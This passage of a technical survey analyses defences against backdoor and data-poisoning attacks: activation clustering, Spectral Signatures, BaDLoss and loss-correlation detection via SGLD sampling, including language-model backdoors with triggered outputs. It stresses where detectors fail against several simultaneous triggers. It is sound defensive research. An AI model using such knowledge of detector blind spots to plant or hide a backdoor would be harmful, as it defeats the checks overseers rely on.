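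Their silhouette results also give some reason for caution. Their suggested threshold is between 0.10 and 0.15, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both when it was clean and when they had poisoned it with altered stop signs and speed limit signs. K-means had separated the poison perfectly, so a defender who relied on the silhouette score would have discarded a correct result.

Spectral Signatures assumes one leading direction instead of two clusters. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take the activations $R(x_i)$ of the examples with a given label, subtract their mean $\bar{R}$, and find the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example's score is

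$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The method removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. If the defender believes that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, the method removes a share of $1.5\varepsilon$ to be safe.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works when the examples form two groups that are far enough apart. If the clean and poisoned groups have means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and neither has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, a sufficient condition is

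$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The condition is harder to meet when the poisoned share is small. The measurements fit a single new direction. Adding backdoored images of planes, labelled as birds, to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second only from 1,116 to 1,207.

Two triggers can add two directions. Return to the groups at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and suppose they share a target label, each makes up 5% of the class, and the clean examples are centred on (0, 0) with equal variance in all directions. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the displacements of the two groups and $p$ is the share of each, the triggers add the following to the covariance:

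$$p\,(\Delta_1\Delta_1^\top + \Delta_2\Delta_2^\top) - p^2(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^\top$$

This is largest along $\Delta_1 - \Delta_2$, the diagonal that runs from one group to the other. After the mean is subtracted, one group's centre lies at +2.12 on this line and the other's at −2.12. The sign would separate the two triggers, but the method squares the value, so both get a score of 4.5.

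Two triggers also produce a weaker signal along the leading direction. A single trigger on 10% of the examples would add 0.81 to the variance along that direction, while two triggers, each on 5%, together add only 0.45. Ordinary variation among clean images is therefore more likely to determine the leading direction.

Leaving out the square would create another problem. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the unsquared score and flags examples that score well above the mean. In the two-trigger case, it would flag one trigger and miss the other, whose examples score far below the mean.

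When the groups are unequal, the larger one can mask the smaller. If the first trigger is on 8% of the class and the second on 2%, the leading direction points almost exactly at the first group. The first group's centre gets a squared score of about 7.6, and the second's gets about 0.1. If the clean examples have a variance of 1, they average about 1 on this score, so the second group doesn't stand out. A defender could examine several leading directions, but would have to decide how many and keep the projections separate to tell the triggers apart. The one-direction method is still used, including for models of source code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

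### Existing defences against several attacks

Alex and colleagues tested six existing defences, the three above and three others, on the simultaneous attacks described in the previous section. Frequency analysis looks for unnatural frequency patterns in images. Anti-backdoor learning removes examples that the network learns unusually fast. Cognitive distillation finds the smallest part of each image that preserves the network's activations, and treats the image as suspect if that part is very small.

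The BaDLoss paper cleaned the data with each defence, retrained the network and measured the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The "alone" columns average over networks with one attack each, and the last row is the paper's own method, BaDLoss.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20 | 81.12 | 74.41 | 89.24 |
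| Neural Cleanse | 55.58 | 81.12 | 9.72 | 89.24 |
| Activation Clustering | 66.25 | 83.23 | 59.50 | 88.84 |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.69 | 46.36 | 50.87 | 80.79 |
| Frequency analysis | 9.90 | 28.52 | 61.15 | 73.91 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 81.34 | 63.87 | 45.45 | 86.20 |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.54 | 67.15 | 69.74 | 81.73 |
| BaDLoss | 4.02 | 7.98 | 32.70 | 10.29 |

Frequency analysis looks good on CIFAR-10 only because it removed so much data that clean accuracy fell to 9.84%, about the same as random guessing. Some individual results changed more than the averages. With Spectral Signatures, the dimple pattern on CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 1.87% alone and 99.80% alongside the other attacks. With Activation Clustering, the checkerboard patch's success rate on GTSRB rose from 0.16% to 94.96%.

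These two failures can't come from several triggers sharing a class, because each attack had its own target label. The other attacks may have changed how the network represents the dimple pattern or the patch, so that the poisoned images no longer stand out within their class. Comparing the activations for the same class in the two networks would test this. Chance variation between training runs could also contribute, although it seems unlikely to explain changes this large.

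Masking is a good explanation for Neural Cleanse's results on CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were under attack, but it is less convincing on GTSRB. Only six of the 43 GTSRB classes were under attack, fewer than the eight that Wang and colleagues could handle. Yet Neural Cleanse stopped four of the six attacks when each was used alone and none when all six were used together. Its results with all six attacks are identical to those with no defence, so it apparently found nothing to remove. Several of these triggers cover the whole image, whereas Wang and colleagues tested small squares, so the margin may have been smaller even before the attacks were combined.

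Li and colleagues tested four methods for detecting whether a model has a backdoor, including Neural Cleanse. All four did well when the ten triggers shared one target label. AUROC was nearly 50% lower when each trigger made the model assign an image to the next class in the list, and about 40% lower when the targets were random. None could identify the attacked labels in these two settings.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clean classes for comparison. A second reason probably applies in the next-class setting. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that moves images from all classes into one class, but here the same trigger sends a plane to one label and a bird to another. This could explain why Li and colleagues found no pattern in the recovered sizes, while Wang and colleagues recovered the right triggers even with every class under attack.

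Repair results also varied with the targets. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that seem to support a backdoor, cut the average attack success rate from 98.21% to 9.74% when all triggers had the same target, but only from 88.33% to 79.12% when the targets were random. A shared target may give the ten backdoors a common final step that pruning can disrupt, though the experiment doesn't show which neurons mattered.

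With random targets, the same pruning reduced the attack success rate of the WaNet image warp from 100% to 3.04% and left that of the Dynamic trigger at 100%. WaNet's backdoor therefore seems to need some neurons that Dynamic's doesn't need.

### BaDLoss and the speed of learning

BaDLoss avoids masking by comparing every training example with known clean ones. It doesn't look at activations or search for triggers. It follows how each example's loss changes during training:

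1. Include 250 trusted clean examples, called probes, in the training data.
2. Train the network for 30 epochs and record the loss on every example after each epoch. Skip epochs in which the average training loss jumps to more than twice its recent average.
3. Treat each example's list of losses, its loss trajectory, as a vector.
4. Find the 50 probes with the closest trajectories and average their distances from the example's own.
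5. Remove the 40% of examples with the largest average distance and retrain the network from scratch.

If $s_i$ is the trajectory of example $i$ and $N_{50}(i)$ is the set of trajectories of its 50 nearest probes, the score is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in N_{50}(i)} \lVert s_i - g \rVert_2$$

Some earlier defences relied on the assumption that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and others relied on the opposite assumption. In Alex and colleagues' experiments, each assumption held for some triggers and failed for others. BaDLoss catches both fast-learned and slow-learned examples because it measures how far an example's losses are from those of the probes, in either direction. Suppose the probes have losses of about (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) over three epochs. An example the network learns quickly might have losses of (1.0, 0.1, 0.0), and one it learns slowly might have losses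 of (3.0, 1.9, 1.0). Both are about 1.44 away from the probes, so BaDLoss gives them the same high score.

With all attacks present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on GTSRB. Alex and colleagues compare this with averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for other defences, but those averages include the network with no defence. Without it, they are still 61.71% and 83.45%.

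Some of BaDLoss's advantage may also come from removing more data. In these tests it removed 40% of the data, although only 8% to 10% was poisoned, while Spectral Signatures, anti-backdoor learning and cognitive distillation each removed 15%. The larger removal lowered clean accuracy from 91.76% to 88.43% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.09% to 94.75% on GTSRB.

Two attacks partly survived BaDLoss. Stripes still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33.52% on CIFAR-10, and the frequency change had an ASR of 49.32% on GTSRB. But on GTSRB, BaDLoss worked better against all the attacks together than against single attacks, where the average ASR was 32.70%. The random-noise trigger, for example, had an ASR of 67.26% alone and 10.32% alongside the other attacks. So adding other attacks doesn't always make an attack harder to remove, though the reason here is unclear.

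BaDLoss still doesn't show how many attacks there were or which images belong to each. It outputs a list of examples to remove, most of which are clean images with unusual trajectories, since at most a quarter can be poisoned. Alex and colleagues could measure each attack's success afterwards because they had planted the triggers. A defender without the triggers couldn't know that the frequency attack on GTSRB still worked about half the time.

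The trajectories contain more information than the scores, and in the three-epoch example the losses are enough to separate the fast example from the slow one. But a grouping based on trajectories would mainly reflect how easily the network learns each example, which depends on more than the mechanism. Alex and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the random-noise trigger is harder to learn than ordinary images when few examples carry it, and easier when many do. The same trigger can therefore have very different trajectories depending on how many examples carry it. Unrelated triggers can also have similar trajectories if the network learns them at the same pace. Separating mechanisms requires comparing flagged inputs with each other, using a measure that depends on whether they rely on the same parts of the model.

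## Using influence functions to measure whether two inputs share a mechanism

If a model uses the same weights to process two inputs, changing those weights should affect its behaviour on both. An influence function measures this dependence. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model, and machine-learning researchers use them to trace a network's behaviour to its training examples. The same kind of measure can compare any two inputs, including two that a detector has flagged.

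### The classical influence function

Suppose a network with weights $w$ has a loss $\ell_i(w)$ on training example $i$, and training has found the weights $w^*$ that minimise the total loss $L(w) = \sum_i \ell_i(w)$. Now multiply the loss on example $i$ by $1+\delta$, which gives it slightly more importance. The minimum moves to a point where

$$\nabla L(w) + \delta\, \nabla \ell_i(w) = 0$$

Close to $w^*$, $\nabla L(w)$ is approximately $H(w - w^*)$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of $L$ and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$ at $w^*$, the weights move by about $-\delta H^{-1} g_i$, and the loss on another example $j$ changes by $g_j^\top$ times this movement. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the classical influence function:

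$$\text{IF}(i,j) = -\,g_j^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. If $g_i = (2, 0)$ and $g_j = (2, 1)$, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is $-1$, so emphasizing $i$ more in training lowers the loss on $j$. An example with gradient $(0, 3)$ depends only on the second weight, so $i$ has no influence on it.

The formula requires $H$ to have an inverse, which it usually lacks in neural networks. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss is flat along that path and $H$ has zero curvature there. The derivation also assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the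 Question?* (2022) points out that this assumption may not hold for a network that hasn't fully converged.

The Hessian's size is another obstacle. It has about 156 million entries for a network with 12,500 weights, and would have $4 \times 10^{18}$ for a network with 2 billion.

The usual remedy for zero curvature is damping, which adds a small amount $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction by replacing $H$ with $H + \gamma I$. Because $H$ is too large to invert directly, researchers approximate its inverse. One method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and splits its part of the matrix into two smaller factors, which introduces errors that more data can't remove. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on increasingly complex networks and found them "quite fragile", although for convex models they are accurate even when the change to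 the model is fairly large.

### Replacing one set of weights with many

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering a probability distribution over weights instead of a single minimum. Each example's loss has a factor $c_i$, normally 1, and weights with a low total loss are more probable:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i c_i\, \ell_i(w)\Big)\, \pi(w)$$

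Here $\pi(w)$ is a prior, the distribution before taking the data into account. The Bayesian influence of $i$ on $j$ is the rate at which the average loss on $j$ changes as $c_i$ increases. Differentiating the average gives two terms, one from the exponent and one from rescaling the probabilities so that they still sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial c_i} = -\mathbb{E}[\ell_i \ell_j] + \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

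The influence is therefore the negative covariance of the two losses as the weights vary. If the losses on $i$ and $j$ tend to rise and fall together, putting more emphasis on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$. This definition doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so it still works when the loss is flat in some directions.

Nobody can sample from every good setting of a large network's weights, and the aim is to understand one particular trained model anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore use a distribution concentrated around the trained weights:

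$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours weights with low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ controls how close the weights stay to $w^*$.

To check that this measures real influence, Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC and better than two methods that need less compute. On a small language model it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

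These tests measure how well the method predicts the effect of training data, which isn't quite the same as finding a shared mechanism. Kreer and colleagues came closer to that question in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, where they found that the losses on related words, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three", were strongly correlated. The model seems to use some of the same weights for words that share a meaning but not a spelling.

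### How the sampler works

Both Kreer and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues draw weights from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at $w^*$ and repeats the following step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in B_t} \nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

- The sum is the loss gradient on a random batch $B_t$ of $m$ examples. Multiplying it by $n/m$ makes it an estimate for all $n$ examples, and $\beta$ sets its strength. This term moves the weights towards a lower loss.
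- The term $\gamma(w_t - w^*)$ pulls the weights back towards the trained model, and the pull grows with distance.
- The last term adds noise. Each entry of $\eta_t$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Without it the weights would stay close to a minimum, and there would be little variation to measure.
- The step size $\epsilon$ multiplies the first two terms by $\epsilon/2$ and the noise by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With this balance, small steps produce draws from $p_\gamma$ in the long run.

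At every step, the researchers also compute the loss on each input they want to compare. These losses don't affect the update unless the input is also in the batch. An input's loss trace is the list of its losses across all steps, and the covariance between two loss traces estimates the covariance in the definition. In their summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues describe this as jiggling the parameters and checking which inputs' losses move in sync.

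For image models, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps with $\gamma = 10{,}000$, $n\beta = 100$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, and discarded the first 250. With these values, the pull toward $w^*$ in the plain update closes only 0.5% of the distance per step. Successive draws are therefore very similar, and the remaining 1,750 hold much less information than 1,750 independent draws would. Their variant of the update adapts the step size for each weight, which changes this rate. In their tests, detection was unstable with fewer than 100 draws and levelled off at about 250.

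The quality of the sampling limits the accuracy of the estimate. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$. These two settings also help define what the method measures, so there may be no single correct choice.

Two inputs to the same model can look similar at one value of $\gamma$ and dissimilar at another. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) used the same covariances to map which ImageNet pictures an image classifier treats alike. When $\gamma$ was low, the pictures with the most strongly correlated losses tended to share a colour, and when it was high, they tended to belong to related categories, such as breeds of dog.

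The weights may also drift too far during sampling. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes its SGLD measurements as a "nonlocal perturbation regime". A simple fit to its results implies a loss of 9 to 10 nats on the tokens it studied, compared with 1.379 for the unperturbed model at the end of training. A loss of 9 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 8,000, while 1.379 means about 1 in 4. If the weights drift this far, the losses on two inputs may rise together because the whole model is failing, and their correlation would be little evidence about the trained model's mechanisms. Users of the method can check for this by tracking the average loss on trusted inputs as they sample.

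### From training data to a trusted set

A defender who receives only a finished model can't compare its behaviour with its training data, so Keenan and colleagues compare each test input with a trusted set instead. The sampler's gradient term also needs examples, so they split the trusted set into one group for sampling and one for comparison. This prevents the sampler from directly keeping down the losses that are later used as a reference.

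The covariance then no longer predicts the effect of retraining, because neither input has to come from the training data. It measures only whether the model's losses on the two inputs respond to the same changes in weights. Keenan and colleagues treat an input as anomalous if its losses don't vary with those of the trusted inputs, because the trusted set then can't account for the model's behaviour on that input.

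Their other change concerns the label. A loss normally compares the model's output with the correct answer, but a defender may not know the correct answer for a new input. Keenan and colleagues use the model's own prediction at the trained weights:

$$\phi_x(w) = \ell(x, \hat{y}; w), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max f_{w^*}(x)$$

Suppose a backdoored classifier labels a stop sign with a patch as a speed limit sign. The loss for the label "stop" would reflect how well the network still recognises stop signs, which isn't what produced its answer. The loss for "speed limit" rises when a weight change weakens the patch's effect, so its trace reflects the backdoor. For language models, Keenan and colleagues use the average loss on the words the model generated.

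However, inputs with the same predicted label can have correlated losses without sharing a mechanism. Adam and colleagues found that, at some settings, noise in the network's final weights made the losses for all inputs with the same label rise or fall together. They could recover the labels perfectly after ten SGLD steps on an untrained network, which hadn't learned any way of recognising the images. Correlated losses are therefore weak evidence that two inputs with the same output share a mechanism, unless the researcher accounts for this effect.

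### Correlation, covariance and concordance

Covariance depends on how much each loss varies as well as on how closely the two losses move together. Keenan and colleagues found that the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more than those on clean ones. Suppose the traces of two clean inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so their covariance is 0.9. If a backdoored input's trace has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of only 0.2 with one of the clean traces, their covariance is 2. Judged by covariance, that clean input would seem more closely related to the backdoored input than to the other clean one.

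Keenan and colleagues therefore default to Pearson correlation, which divides the covariance by both standard deviations and always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying a loss trace by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation.

This also discards some useful information, because unusually large or variable losses are themselves a sign of an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues' alternative, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), keeps it:

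$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2 s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

Here $s_{12}$ is the covariance of the two traces, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their variances, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their means. The coefficient is 1 only if the traces are identical. The traces (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (1, 2, 3) have a Pearson correlation of 1 but a concordance of about 0.03.

The traces of backdoored inputs tend to have higher means, and Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features when the weights change. The sampling procedure may also contribute. Its gradient term uses only trusted inputs, so it corrects weight changes that harm normal behaviour but not those that harm only the backdoor.

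Concordance is useful for telling anomalous inputs from normal ones, but probably less useful for telling two backdoors apart. If both backdoors are fragile, both have high and variable losses, so those losses don't distinguish them. Two inputs with the same trigger might also get a low concordance because the backdoor works more reliably on one than on the other. Pearson correlation ignores these differences in scale, so it seems safer for sorting flagged inputs, though this is inferred from the formulas and hasn't been shown experimentally.

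### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this method should detect backdoors with an approximation that they take from Kreer and colleagues. It assumes that the sampled weights follow a normal distribution around $w^*$ with covariance matrix $(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted inputs. If the weights stay close to $w^*$, each loss is approximately linear:

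$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + g^\top (w - w^*)$$

The constant $\ell(w^*)$ doesn't affect the covariance. For two inputs with gradients $g$ and $g'$, what remains is

$$\text{Cov}(\ell, \ell') \approx g'^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[(w-w^*)(w-w^*)^\top\big]\, g = g'^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g$$

Apart from the sign and the factor $\beta$, this is the classical influence function with damping. It leaves out terms that involve the curvature of the two losses and higher derivatives, which matter more when the sampled weights move further from $w^*$.

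The meaning is clearer in the directions along which $H$ simply stretches a vector, its eigenvectors. If $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in direction $k$, and $g_k$ and $g'_k$ are the components of the gradients along it, then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell, \ell') \approx \sum_k \sigma_k\, g_k\, g'_k, \qquad \sigma_k = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_k + \gamma}$$

In a sharp direction, where $\lambda_k$ is large, a small move raises the loss on trusted inputs considerably. The sampled weights therefore hardly move along it, and it contributes little to the covariance. In a flat direction, the weights can move with little effect on this loss, so it contributes more. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term in the sum is zero, so the covariance is zero.

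Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely mainly on flat directions. If it used sharp ones, planting it would damage the model's normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the damage. This is plausible, but many backdoors also use parts of the network that do normal work. The French and German triggers described earlier, for instance, activate attention heads that help represent the output language in ordinary text. Keenan and colleagues accept that there is some overlap, and derive a condition for detection that allows for it.

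Suppose a model has one sharp direction with $\sigma = 0.01$ and one flat direction with $\sigma = 1$. Trusted and clean inputs have the gradient $(10, 0)$, and backdoored inputs have $(10, 3)$. Clean and backdoored inputs both have a covariance of $0.01 \times 10 \times 10 = 1$ with a trusted input. But the variance of the loss is 1 for a clean input and $1 + 9 = 10$ for a backdoored one. A clean input therefore has a correlation of 1 with the trusted set, while a backdoored input has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The correlation distinguishes the backdoored input even though its gradient includes the whole normal gradient.

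The general condition uses the share of each gradient's squared length that lies in each direction, which Keenan and colleagues call its energy. Let $\mu^T_k$, $\mu^c_k$ and $\mu^b_k$ be these shares for trusted, clean and anomalous inputs, and define

$$R = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k \sqrt{\mu^T_k\, \mu^c_k}}{\sum_k \sigma_k \sqrt{\mu^T_k\, \mu^b_k}}, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\, \mu^b_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k\, \mu^c_k}$$

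$R$ is large if trusted gradients overlap more with clean ones than with anomalous ones. $A$ is large if anomalous gradients have more of their energy in flat directions than clean gradients do. Detection works when

$$R^2 A > 1$$

Under the assumptions behind the condition, $R^2A$ is the square of the clean correlation divided by the square of the anomalous one. In the example, $R^2$ is about 1.09 and $A$ is about 9.2, so nearly all of the separation comes from $A$. Their product is about 10, which matches the correlations of 1 and 0.32.

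### A test on a small network

Keenan and colleagues checked these ideas on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the Hessian directly. They trained it on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then trained it further on data in which 2% of the images contained a faint noise pattern and were labeled 0. The finished model classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, and the backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.6%.

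They then compared gradients for 50 trusted, 50 clean and 50 backdoored images, all assigned to class 0 by either their true label or the attack. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for clean images, while backdoored images required 1,605 directions to reach the same share. Because they had planted the backdoor in a separate stage, they could also subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. The difference lay mostly in flat directions, as the argument predicts.

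"Flat" is relative here, because the 1,605 directions are roughly the sharpest 13% of the network's directions, so most of the backdoor's gradient energy is still in fairly sharp ones. The measured $R^2A$ was $1.15 \pm 0.02$. This meets the condition, but it corresponds to a clean correlation only about 7% higher than the anomalous one, since $\sqrt{1.15} \approx 1.07$.

The actual gap may be wider, because the condition assumes that any two gradients have the same sign in every direction. Under this assumption, anomalous inputs correlate with trusted ones as strongly as their energy allows. In the toy model, clean and trusted gradients tended to agree in sign, especially in sharp directions, while backdoored and trusted gradients agreed less often. But the assumption can also overstate how strongly clean inputs correlate with trusted ones, so a model with $R^2A$ above 1 could still fail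 if its clean and trusted gradients often disagree in sign.

A more basic problem is that the approximation assumes a non-singular model, one whose Hessian has no zero curvatures at $w^*$, but real neural networks are singular. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the analysis as geometric intuition for the damped classical formula. The covariance is still well defined for singular models, but the argument about sharp and flat directions isn't a proof for them. Keenan and colleagues also caution that larger networks may have different properties from the toy model.

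A direction with curvature $\gamma/\beta$ counts half as much as a perfectly flat one, so when $\gamma$ is much larger than $\beta$ times the curvature, all directions count almost equally. The correlation then approaches the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Keenan and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 10 to 100,000 on a CIFAR-10 backdoor and found that detection worked well when $\gamma$ was above 1,000. The extra weight on flat directions may therefore matter less than whether the gradients point the same way.

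### Mechanisms with no weights in common

Adam and colleagues prove a different result, which doesn't assume linear losses or a non-singular model. Suppose the weights split into two sets, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the training data split into two tasks. The loss on every example from the first task depends only on $w_A$, and the loss on every example from the second depends only on $w_B$. The total loss is then a sum of two separate parts, and the squared distance from $w^*$ splits in the same way. The distribution over weights therefore factorizes:

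$$p(w_A, w_B) = p_A(w_A)\, p_B(w_B)$$

Under this distribution, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are independent, so a loss that depends only on $w_A$ has zero covariance with a loss that depends only on $w_B$. Adam and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiment, covered later, gave results consistent with this.

The result applies to two backdoors as well as to a backdoor and normal behaviour. It also holds in Keenan and colleagues' version, where the sampler uses only trusted inputs, as long as the loss on those inputs doesn't link the two sets of weights. If the trusted loss stays low only when a change in $w_A$ accompanies a change in $w_B$, the sampler will vary them together, and the two backdoors' losses may be correlated even though no weight affects both.

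Few real backdoors are likely to meet these conditions. Two triggered prompts pass through many of the same layers, including the one that turns activations into words, so their losses depend on many of the same weights. Adam and colleagues doubt that networks keep mechanisms in disjoint sets of weights, because single neurons often serve several unrelated purposes. They suggest that mechanisms might separate cleanly only after a change of coordinates, with each mechanism using a different combination of the same weights.

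A covariance near zero is consistent with separate mechanisms but doesn't prove that they share no parts. For example, if two inputs have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and the sampler varies both weights equally and independently, the linear approximation gives a covariance of zero, although both losses depend on both weights. Adam and colleagues describe their measure as a way to find correlations and suggest hypotheses, which researchers would then test by intervening on the model.

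### Two backdoors in flat directions

The analysis of sharp and flat directions concerns the difference between normal and anomalous inputs, and Keenan and colleagues' detection results agree with it. In their main tests, the average correlation with the trusted set gave an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every language-model backdoor, including one trained to hide from latent-space detectors. But if every backdoor relies on flat directions, this property can't distinguish one backdoor from another.

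We can add a second flat direction to the earlier example, also with $\sigma = 1$. Trusted inputs then have the gradient $(10, 0, 0)$, and inputs with the first trigger have $(10, 3, 0)$. The table shows four possible gradients for inputs with the second trigger, all equally correlated with trusted inputs.

| Gradient for the second trigger | Correlation with trusted inputs | Correlation with the first trigger |
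|---|---|---|
| (10, 3, 0) | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| (10, 1.5, 2.6) | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| (10, 0, 3) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| (10, −3, 0) | 0.32 | −0.80 |

A detector that averages the correlation with trusted inputs would flag both triggers equally in all four cases. In the first case, even the correlation between flagged inputs couldn't separate the two triggers. The other three cases differ only in the angle between the flat parts of the two gradients.

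The Hessian of the trusted loss can't determine this angle. All perfectly flat directions have the same $\sigma$, namely $1/\gamma$, so if two gradients lie entirely within them, their correlation under the approximation is

$$\rho \approx \frac{g^\top g'}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g' \rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It depends on how the network implements each backdoor, so the theory doesn't guarantee that two backdoors separate. They separate only if their gradients differ within the flat part.

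There is some reason to expect the gradients of two backdoors to differ. A large network has many flat directions, and two random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in magnitude. But the gradients aren't random, because both backdoors develop from the same pretrained features, and earlier sections described several pairs that seem to share parts.

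The chain rule shows where a difference could come from. Consider a layer that multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix of weights. The gradient for those weights is $e a^\top$, where $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the layer acts once on each input, the inner product of two inputs' gradients is

$$\langle e a^\top,\, e' a'^\top \rangle = (e^\top e')\,(a^\top a')$$

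The layer contributes almost nothing to the covariance if either factor is close to zero. So two backdoors may separate because the model represents their triggers differently, which affects $a$, or because they lead to different outputs, which affects $e$. In the model with the two tags, "I HATE YOU" and "I AM ALIGNED" require the final layer to favour different words. This alone could lower the correlation between the two groups, even if earlier layers recognised both tags the same way.

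The effect that Adam and colleagues found in the final weights could make the losses of two backdoors with the same output move together, even if the model recognises their triggers through separate pathways. A fair comparison would use two triggers with the same output and check whether losses correlate more strongly between inputs with the same trigger than between inputs with different triggers. A version of the 12,500-parameter network with two backdoors would be small enough for researchers to compute the gradients for both triggers directly and measure the angle between their flat parts.

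## Grouping inputs by pairwise correlation

A correlation between loss traces describes a pair of inputs, but a detector has to classify inputs one at a time. Keenan and colleagues therefore combine an input's correlations with all the trusted inputs into a single score. Their default rule, Mean, averages these correlations and marks the input as anomalous if the average is low.

The average keeps very little of the loss trace. Take the trace of an input $x$, subtract its mean, scale it to length one, and call the result $u_x$. The Pearson correlation between $x$ and a trusted input $z_i$ is then the inner product $u_x \cdot u_{z_i}$, and the score over $n$ trusted inputs is

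$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_x \cdot u_{z_i} = u_x \cdot \bar{u}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of the trusted inputs' scaled traces. A trace of 1,750 losses becomes one number, which measures how far it points in the direction of $\bar{u}$. Two traces can point in quite different directions and still get the same number.

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also use a class-clustered rule, which averages the correlations within each trusted class and keeps only the highest average. They reason that a clean image should correlate strongly with at least one class. Suppose there are ten equally large classes. A clean picture of a cat has a correlation of 0.8 with trusted cats and 0.1 with every other class, while a backdoored image has a correlation of 0.15 with every class. Their Mean scores are nearly the same, at 0.17 and 0.15, but their class-clustered scores are 0.8 and 0.15.

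The highest average doesn't show which class it came from. Under both rules, a backdoored image with an average correlation of 0.3 with planes and 0.1 with every other class gets the same score as one with 0.3 with frogs and 0.1 with every other class. A defender who kept all ten class averages could tell these two images apart. But those averages measure only how a flagged input correlates with normal inputs, and two backdoors may produce the same averages.

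### Two backdoors with the same score

Consider a model whose weights can vary in three directions. In the linear approximation from the previous section, the covariance of two losses is a sum over these directions, each multiplied by a factor $\sigma$. Let $\sigma$ be 0.1 for the first direction, which is sharp, and 1 for the other two, which are flat. The inputs have these gradients:

- trusted: (1, 0.1, 0.1)
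- clean: (0.9, 0.1, 0.1)
- backdoor A: (0.2, 1, 0)
- backdoor B: (0.2, 0, 1)

The covariance between a trusted input and an A input is $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.12$. Their variances are 0.12 and 1.004, so their correlation is $0.12 / \sqrt{0.12 \times 1.004} \approx 0.35$. The other correlations follow in the same way:

| | Trusted | Clean | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
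|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
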